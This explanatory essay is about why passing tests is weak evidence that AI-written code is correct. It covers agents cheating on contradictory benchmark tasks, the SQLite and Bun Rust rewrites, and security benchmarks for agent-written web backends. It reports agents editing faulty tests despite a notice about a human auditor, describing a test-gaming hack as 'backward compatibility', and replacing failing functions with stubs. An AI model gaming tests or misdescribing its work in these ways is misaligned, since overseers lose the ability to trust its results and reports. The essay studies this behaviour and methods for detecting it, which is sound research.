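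Another remedy is to let the agent end a task by asking for human help. When Zhong and colleagues did this, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The agents did slightly worse on the solvable tasks, and in real use a person would have to look into every request.

Biyani and Dvijotham's system, SpecGuard, looks for conflicts between a task's description and its tests before the agent starts. An LLM writes a formal specification from the description without seeing the tests, and separately translates the tests into the same formal language. The proof checker Lean then confirms whether the two conflict. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected 57% of the conflicts in altered tasks and raised a false alarm on 6% of unaltered ones.

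False alarms matter because most tasks are sound. Suppose 50 tasks in 1,000 contain a conflict. SpecGuard would flag about 28 of them, along with 57 sound tasks, so only a third of its warnings would be right. Also holding back the tasks on which it gave no verdict would catch about 46 of the 50 but delay about 228 sound tasks. The computing costs 26 cents a task, which is little compared with the cost of the time people would spend checking.

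The paper emphasises that SpecGuard wrongly cleared only 8% of the conflicts, compared with 40% for an LLM judge that read the tests and the code. But the judge detected slightly more conflicts (60%) and raised fewer false alarms (2.3%), so someone who acts only on warnings would do at least as well with the judge. SpecGuard's advantages are that it usually returns "inconclusive" when it misses a conflict and can often supply a proof. The proof can be trusted only if the translation is faithful, and a manual audit found it faithful in 52 of 60 cases.

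Reviewing an agent's work afterwards catches fewer violations on large projects. Zhong and colleagues gave LLMs the full record of each attempt that had passed an impossible task. The LLMs recognised 86% to 89% of the violations on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, the task was to make Django prefer the new names of two database settings to the outdated ones, but the altered test required an outdated name to take precedence. The agent wrote code to pass the test and described it as "backward compatibility", which the reviewing model accepted.

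Using more reviewers does not necessarily settle whether an agent cheated. *ProgramBench* (2026) used nine LLM judges to look for cheating by agents that had internet access while building whole programs from scratch. It reports that the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models.

Having an agent review its own work takes fewer resources but is unreliable. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier experiment, the share of runs that improved only the visible score fell from 79% to 62% when the agent reviewed its work after a random 15% of steps, but did not fall when it did so after 10% or 20%. On a second set of tasks, a review after each improvement in the visible score raised the share from 44% to 65%.

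Ozer and Nti tried telling the agents that a human auditor would check every change. Kimi K3's rate fell from 95% to 43% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 97% to 75%, but the notice made little or no difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus or Gemini 3.6 Flash. In one attempt, Qwen3.7-Plus edited the faulty test anyway and wrote in its reasoning that a human auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary".

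## Whole programs rebuilt against a test suite: SQLite and Bun

Rebuilding an existing program should be an easy case for functional checks, because the old program can supply the right answers and its developers may already have written thousands of tests. Two AI-written rewrites from 2026, both in the programming language Rust, passed their tests but turned out very differently. A version of the database SQLite found the right data, but far too slowly. A new version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, now runs inside a widely used product.

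### Right answers, 20,000 times slower

SQLite is a small database that phone apps, web browsers and many other programs use to store their data. In March 2026, someone posting as KatanaLarp compared it with a version that an LLM had rewritten in Rust. According to a summary of the comparison, gu-log's *Your LLM Isn't Writing Correct Code* (2026), the rewrite compiled, passed all its tests, and could read and write SQLite's file format. But it took about 20,000 times as long as SQLite to do a set of lookups (1,815 milliseconds compared with 0.09).

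The lookups were by primary key, the column that identifies each row of a table, such as a customer number. An index is a sorted structure that lets a database find a row without reading all the others. SQLite keeps the rows of an ordinary table in a tree sorted by row number. If a user declares a whole-number column as the primary key, SQLite uses that column as the row number, so the table serves as its own index.

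The part of a database that decides how to carry out a request is called the query planner. When a program asks for customer 500,000, the planner has to do three things:

1. Notice that the request is for one particular customer number.
2. Recognise that the customer number is the primary key, and therefore the number by which the tree is sorted.
3. Choose to search the tree.

The rewrite's planner failed at the second step because it treated the primary key as an ordinary column. Without an index, the only way to find a value in a column is to check every row in the table. This still finds only customer 500,000, so the answer is right.

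The cost depends on the size of the table. Suppose that each step of a tree search rules out half of the remaining rows. (SQLite's real tree branches more widely, so it has fewer levels.)

| Rows in the table | Steps to search the tree | Rows read without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 1,000,000,000 |

A thousand lookups in a table of a million rows would take about 20,000 steps with the tree, but without it the database would read a billion rows.

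The factor of 20,000 that KatanaLarp measured therefore depends on the size of the table. It would be larger for a bigger table, and nobody would notice a difference with a table of ten rows. Programmers often test with tables of about that size because they are quick to set up and easy to check.

More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the results of these lookups would have matched even if somebody had compared both programs' answers to every possible request. The tests left out the speed requirement, or at least they can't have set a meaningful time limit for lookups in a large table.

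Such a test is not hard to write. It can check how the search time grows with the table, which depends less on the computer than a limit in milliseconds does. When a table grows from 10,000 rows to a million, a tree search goes from 14 steps to 20, while reading the whole table takes 100 times as long. A test that fails if the time grows more than tenfold would distinguish the two on almost any machine. SQLite also has a command, `EXPLAIN QUERY PLAN`, that shows whether a request will search the tree or scan the table.

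The figures come from one pseudonymous person, KatanaLarp, who measured one version of the project, and a mistake like this may be easy to fix once found. The case is useful because the encouraging evidence was all true. The program did compile, pass its tests and read the right files.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and developers also use it to install packages and run tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is its creator's account of the rewrite. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He therefore has an interest in the rewrite looking like a success, but Bun's code and tests are public, so other people can check much of what he reports.

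The old version was in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Bun kept having bugs in which it used memory after freeing it, freed it twice, or never freed it. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, so compiling is stronger evidence of correctness in Rust than in most languages. That evidence is weaker for code inside blocks marked "unsafe", which held about 4% of the new code.

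Sumner doesn't blame Zig, and says that its other users didn't have these bugs. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is blunter in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He recalls that Sumner, in his early years with Zig, took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. If Kelley is right, some of the improvement may come from reworking old code rather than from changing languages.

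Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. The rewrite ran from 3 to 14 May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The final change added 1,009,272 lines. At Anthropic's public prices, the rewrite would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

He asked for a mechanical translation that kept the old program's structure. Claude wrote a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones, then tried it on three files before starting on the rest. For each piece of work, one copy of the model wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong.

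One fault they found was in code that handed a communication channel to a software library to close. The library closes such channels a moment later, but Rust would have freed the channel's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled, even though the move to Rust was meant to prevent this kind of bug.

Claude also took a shortcut like those in the previous section. When its task was to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with stubs (empty stand-ins). It also started writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

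### Tests written for the old program

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and check what Bun does when it runs a program. They don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the same tests could run on both the original and the rewrite. In a July 2026 post, the software developer Simon Willison called this a crucial factor in the rewrite and described the tests as a conformance suite, one that any implementation of the program should pass (Willison 2026). SQLite's developers also publish a large set of tests, but many rely on the internals of the original program, so they are much harder to reuse for a rewrite.

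| Platform | Test files | Tests | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian Linux | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

An assertion is a single check within a test, such as whether a result equals 5. The table counts each time Bun ran an assertion, so one inside a loop is counted on every repetition. This probably explains why Windows had only 5% fewer tests than Linux but 27% fewer assertions. The number of tests is a better guide to how much the suite covers.

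The Rust version passed the whole suite on every platform before Sumner merged it. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he checked by hand that the tests were running. The check was sensible because Farrag's study of code review found a set of tests that nothing ever called.

Passing the tests was stronger evidence of correctness for the Bun port than for the SQLite rewrite, for two reasons. First, Bun's developers had written the tests before the port began, to catch faults in a program that people relied on, so a model that misunderstood a feature could not have built the same misunderstanding into the tests. Second, the port was more likely to be right before any test ran, because it was translated from working code and reviewed by other copies of the model. In the first section's formula, a broad suite lowers f, the share of invalid programs that pass, and careful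 translation raises p, the share of programs that are valid before testing.

However, the agents could see the tests and kept working until the tests passed, so the result is weaker evidence that the code is correct than a pass on held-out tests would be. But the agents also had the Zig code, and translating it correctly was usually the easiest way to make a test pass.

A test suite inherited from the old program also misses the kinds of bugs it missed there. By July the new version had fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig release. One of them leaked about 3 MB of memory each time Bun bundled a certain project (combined its source files for release). After 2,000 builds in a row, the old version was using 6,745 MB and the new one 609 MB. The suite had evidently not led anyone to fix these bugs in the Zig version, so a port that copied them all might well have passed.

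At least one test failed because the new version was better. The test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun reported an error, because the old version ran out of memory at that depth. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file without crashing. This counted as a failure, even though the test's title shows that the test was meant to check that Bun didn't crash.

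### Regressions after a perfect score

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (faults in things that used to work) that the port had introduced, and all of them had been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

One bug came from a line that added a file to the list Bun uses to refresh a web page while a developer is editing it, and also checked that the file had landed in the right place. In the original Zig, the line was inside an `assert`, which always runs the code it contains. Claude translated this as Rust's `debug_assert!`, which runs only in debug builds, the versions developers use to look for faults. The release build, the version that goes to users, left out the whole line, so Bun never added the file and page refreshing broke in some projects, though it still worked in debug builds.

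Another fault came from an unfinished part of the translation. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the Zig version had room for 2,048 in each. Claude used 64, with a comment that the number was a placeholder, and nobody replaced it. That cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached the limit, and Bun crashed. Like the slow lookups in the SQLite rewrite, this fault appears only when the input is large.

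The crash also exposed an off-by-one error in the original Zig code, which could go one place past the end of a list. Claude had copied the error into the Rust version. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version would have written over whatever came next in memory, whereas the Rust version detected the error and stopped the program. A crash is bad for the user, but it is much easier to find than a silent failure.

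Other checks found more bugs. In the week of the merge, according to *2026 W20* (2026), a digest of changes to the project, Bun's developers began using Miri, a tool that detects certain memory errors in Rust, and fixed a serious one in code that managed a collection of objects. They also set up fuzzing, in which one program feeds another a huge number of automatically generated inputs, for the parts of Bun that read files such as JavaScript and CSS. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes. So few fixes from so much testing is reassuring about those parts of Bun, but each was for something the test suite had missed.

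### Speed in the Bun port

In Sumner's speed tests, the new version handled 3% to 5% more web requests per second than the old one and built one sample application in 13.03 seconds instead of 13.62. Some of Bun's ordinary tests also check for memory leaks, and others have time limits, so a 20,000-fold slowdown in a common operation would probably have made a test fail.

Translating the code line by line also gave some protection. If the old code uses an index to find an item, the port will normally do the same, even if no test requires it. A rewrite that only has to reproduce the original's answers lacks this protection.

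Slow operations still got through. The release notes for a later version, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026), describe two:

- Printing an object took time proportional to the square of the number of its properties. For an object with 16,000 properties, the fix cut the time from 140 milliseconds to 3.2.
- In one large project, a command to install packages took 12.9 seconds even when there was nothing to install. After the fix it took 23 milliseconds, about 560 times less.

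The notes don't list either as a regression, so both problems may be older than the port. Either way, Bun had more than a million assertions and still did some things correctly but far more slowly than necessary. Sumner's measurements covered common tasks, and a benchmark of a simple web server wouldn't show that printing a very large object is slow.

### What users found

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Its typical start-up time on Linux fell from 517 milliseconds to 464. Sumner writes that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer, and concludes that the port is running on millions of devices.

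This is strong evidence, because real use tests a program in ways nobody planned. But it comes from one application, Claude Code, which uses only some of Bun's features. A fault in the other features could go unnoticed however many people run Claude Code.

Prisma, a company that hosts other people's applications, tested the Rust port on two problems it had had with the old version of Bun: memory leaks, and database connections that didn't recover after the company paused and resumed a machine. One of its engineers told Sumner that the port handled both perfectly. Prisma then launched a public test of its service on a preview release of the new Bun. Its engineers had chosen tests that matched failures they cared about, so passing them was more relevant to their decision than passing another thousand general assertions would have been.

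The first stable release followed on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner et al., 2026) reports that by then Bun was also passing 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older program it is designed to replace. Those tests come from a separate project, so they can reveal where Bun's developers misunderstood what Node.js does. Bun passed 97% of the Node.js tests for several of the most important components, such as the one for reading and writing files. But its developers had worked towards passing these tests, so the tests weren't held out either.

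Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* fixed 202 issues, and the notes describe 15 of the faults as regressions in version 1.4.0. Among other things, Bun had been giving up too early on web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less, and one way of deleting a folder with its contents had stopped working. The notes don't say how many of the 15 came from the port, and the release had changed a great deal else, so they can't simply be added to Sumner's 19. They do suggest that his count in July, before most users had the new version, was too early to be final. (The next release, Bun v1.4.2, fixed two more regressions, but both had first appeared in 1.4.1, months after the translation was finished.)

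## Web applications that work but can be broken into

People often leave security, like speed, out of both the request and the tests. Security is also harder to test than whether an intended use succeeds, because it requires every unintended use to fail, including uses the developer never thought of.

Suppose a shop's website lets customers download their invoices. The program takes the file name in the customer's request, looks for that file in the invoices folder and sends it back. In a file name, `..` means "the folder above", so a request for `../passwords.txt` points outside the invoices folder. A safe program works out where the requested file is and sends it only if it is inside the invoices folder.

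| Request | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice that exists | sends it | sends it |
| An invoice that doesn't exist | error | error |
| `../passwords.txt` | sends it | error |

Both versions pass the obvious functional tests in the first two rows. Only the test in the third row distinguishes them, and a developer who is thinking about invoices may never write it.

Even the version with the check will send a customer somebody else's invoice if the customer guesses its file name, because that file is in the right folder. Preventing this requires a rule about who may see which invoice, and the request for a download function didn't include one.

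Ordinary use is also a poor test of security. Customers could download invoices for years without anyone typing `..`. A fault that appears by accident once in a billion requests may hardly matter, but an attacker looks for that request and sends it on purpose.

### Scoring the same program twice

A program that does nothing is very hard to break into, so a security score means little on its own. Several benchmarks therefore test whether each program works and whether it is secure, and count the programs that pass both tests.

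In the benchmark BaxBench (2025), a model writes a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each to be written in 14 programming frameworks. Security experts wrote attacks for each application, and the benchmark runs them against the finished program. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 81% of its programs working and 60% both working and withstanding the attacks. The 21-point difference means that 26% of the working programs were insecure (21/81).

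Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes from 186 features of real Python projects. (Vibe coding means describing what you want to an AI and barely reviewing the code.) A human developer had first written each feature with a security fault and later fixed it. The researchers removed each feature and had an agent rewrite it from a description that didn't mention the fault. They then ran the project's functional tests and a set of security tests, mostly adapted from those the developers had added with the fix. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best agent produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% also passed the security tests.

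One of its failures was in Django's function for checking passwords. The agent's version gave the right answers, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version runs a dummy check first, so every response takes about the same time. Without that check, an attacker can time the responses to learn which usernames exist. A test that checks only the function's answers can't detect the difference in timing.

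Agents from 2026 write working code much more often. The security company Endor Labs runs SusVibes on commercial agents, and its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* has results up to April 2026. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is larger and newer, with 450 tasks in seven programming languages made from 150 real vulnerabilities in web applications and other software. The task specifications never mention security, and hidden tests replay a known attack against the running program.

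| Benchmark | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure, of those that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes (Endor Labs) | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
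| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

("Secure" here means only that the program passed the benchmark's security tests.)

A functional score is a poor guide to which agent is safer. In earlier results from March, Endor Labs gave Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 a functional score of 84.4%, almost the same as the 84.9% for Cursor with GPT-5.5. But only 7.8% of the Opus 4.6 solutions also passed the security tests, so 91% of the working ones were insecure.

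Every task in SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark comes from code where someone had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured the harder cases, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. Results on simpler tasks are much better. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 119 short functions that each involve some security risk. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of programs that worked was 13 percentage points higher than the share that were also secure, compared with a gap of 64 points on the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

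The short functions show progress more clearly because every model had the same tasks. The changes that Santos de Moura and colleagues report imply that OpenAI's gap was about 30 points for GPT-4o in 2024 and 10 for GPT-5 in 2025, compared with 13 for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's newest large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still had a gap of 28 points. Its programs also ran users' text as code again, a mistake that had almost disappeared with its predecessor. A new version can therefore be better overall but more prone to the fault that matters to a particular application.

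### Faults that careful programming doesn't prevent

Wu and colleagues grouped the vulnerabilities by the kind of defence they need. The six models did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts were both working and secure. A typical defence is to check that a list isn't empty before reading its first item, which a good programmer does anyway. The models did worst where the defence is a rule that the specification doesn't state. 2.4% of attempts succeeded when the program had to refuse to fetch certain addresses, and 0.7% when it had to withhold certain data.

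The code written for one task lacks the same check as the code in the invoice example. LocalAI, a program for running AI models on a server, has a function that fetches a file from an address the user supplies. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests, because it would read any file on the server and return the contents. The official fix checks that the file is inside the folder for models. None of the six language models tested included this check.

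More testing by the agent doesn't help if it covers only normal use. Kimi K3 had to write a feature that imports settings from an uploaded archive. The 33 checks it wrote led it to fix its handling of damaged archives. But it read the uploaded text with a library's default settings, which let the text create arbitrary objects inside the program. An attacker could use that to write files on the server. The code passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode, and their code passed both sets.

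### What a reminder changes

Asking for secure code is an obvious remedy. Wu and colleagues reran four models with one sentence added to the prompt, a request for an implementation that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure, of those that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 72% → 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 76% → 56% |
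| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 75% → 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 76% → 73% |

The one-sentence reminder produced a large improvement for three of the four models, with little or no loss of function. These models could evidently prevent many of the faults they had left in. But the reminder barely helped with withholding data or refusing addresses, where a model has to work out an unstated rule.

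The 2025 results were less encouraging. The standard prompt in SusVibes already included a general reminder about security, and with it 11.8% of Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions were secure. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger measures. When the agent first had to pick the likely risks from a list, the share of secure solutions rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. When the researchers told it exactly which type of fault to avoid, 15.1% were secure and 55.4% worked. On 186 tasks, these gains are only five or six more secure solutions. Some solutions that had been secure and working no longer worked, perhaps because the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements.

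The two studies don't directly conflict. SusVibes measured the effect of adding stronger advice to a reminder, while Wu and colleagues, using newer models, measured the effect of a reminder compared with no reminder.

Agents also write less secure code when the code already in a project is insecure, even if they are reminded about security. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in projects whose existing code was either secure or insecure. On 96 web backends, insecure applications in neighbouring folders lowered the share of programs that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, even though the new program didn't depend on them. The effect was much larger in 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to study the surrounding code. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure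 code for these tasks 91% of the time when similar code nearby was secure, and 42% when it was insecure. A security reminder raised these figures to 100% and 68%.

Asking an agent to review its code afterwards may be worthwhile. Sun and colleagues took insecure C and C++ code that three agents had written and asked each agent whether its own code contained any bugs. The agents named the specific fault in 64% to 76% of cases. Without being asked, they warned about the fault in at most 12% of their final reports, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The researchers didn't ask agents that had written secure code, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

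### Whether people do any better

People make the same mistakes, which is why these benchmarks exist. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks for SusVibes where the original human version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests. People therefore score zero for security on these tasks, below even the weakest agent. The comparison is unfair to them because the benchmark leaves out all the features that developers wrote securely the first time.

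None of these studies gave developers and models the same requests, which a fair comparison would require. The closest evidence is an older experiment that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite, in which developers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who didn't, and were more confident that it was secure. The assistant used an early model and people were still writing the code, so we can infer little from the experiment about a 2026 agent working alone.

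Some of the faults in the models' code are copied from human code. Security experts on Wu's team read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. If people and models turn out to introduce vulnerabilities equally often, that will be a reason not to single out AI-written code, but the functional tests will be no better at finding the faults, since they missed the human ones too.

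### Putting security into the specification and the tests

Another objection is that the fault lies with the request. If the specification said that the invoice program must never send a file from outside the folder, a developer could test that like any other requirement.

Testing whether a web application both works and resists attack is becoming cheaper. Von Arx and colleagues built a system in which LLMs write a description of a web application, its functional tests and a set of attacks. Each new application costs less than $4 in computing and takes a person about 15 minutes to check, compared with three hours to write one by hand.

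But security tests can be as weak as any others. Wu and colleagues started with a collection of public vulnerabilities that came with tests, and found that many of the tests searched the source code for certain words instead of running an attack. A vulnerable program could pass some of them if it contained the right comment. The team rewrote the tests and confirmed that each set rejected a vulnerable program even when the whole fix was pasted in as comments.

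Someone also has to think of the requirement. A standard list can cover common faults, such as accepting `..` in a file name, but only the shop's owner can say whether an accountant may see every customer's invoices.

Sometimes a software library can enforce the requirement instead. Websites often give a logged-in user a signed token, and the program that checks the token should accept only the expected signing method. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of the working programs in Go got this check wrong, compared with 4% of those in Python. The Python library requires code to specify the permitted method before reading a token, so almost all the Python programs specified one.

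### Surviving a fixed set of attacks

A program that withstands a benchmark's attacks may still be vulnerable to others. Dijkstra's point that testing can't show the absence of bugs applies even more strongly to security, because an attacker can keep trying new inputs after the tests have finished.

Von Arx and colleagues used their system to write new attacks for the 28 BaxBench applications, then ran these and the experts' original attacks on the same 2,227 working programs. The new attacks marked more than twice as many programs as insecure, but missed 164 that the experts' attacks had caught, mostly because they didn't check whether the program stored passwords as plain text. The experts' attacks had therefore caught fewer than half of the programs that at least one set marked as insecure.

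Few of the extra detections are likely to be mistakes, since the researchers read all 71 new security tests and found only one unsound. They left out attacks that try to overload a program, because tests for these often penalised programs for lacking limits that the specification never set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working programs 83% of the time on the 40 new, mostly harder applications that their system created, about as often as on BaxBench. Only 36% of all its programs were both working and secure, so 57% of the working ones failed the security tests, compared with 26% on BaxBench.

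The insecure shares in the tables above are therefore best read as minimums for those tasks. The Last Secure Code Benchmark runs an average of about seven security tests per task, all aimed at the vulnerability that the original project once had. A program that avoids that vulnerability counts as secure even if it has a different one.
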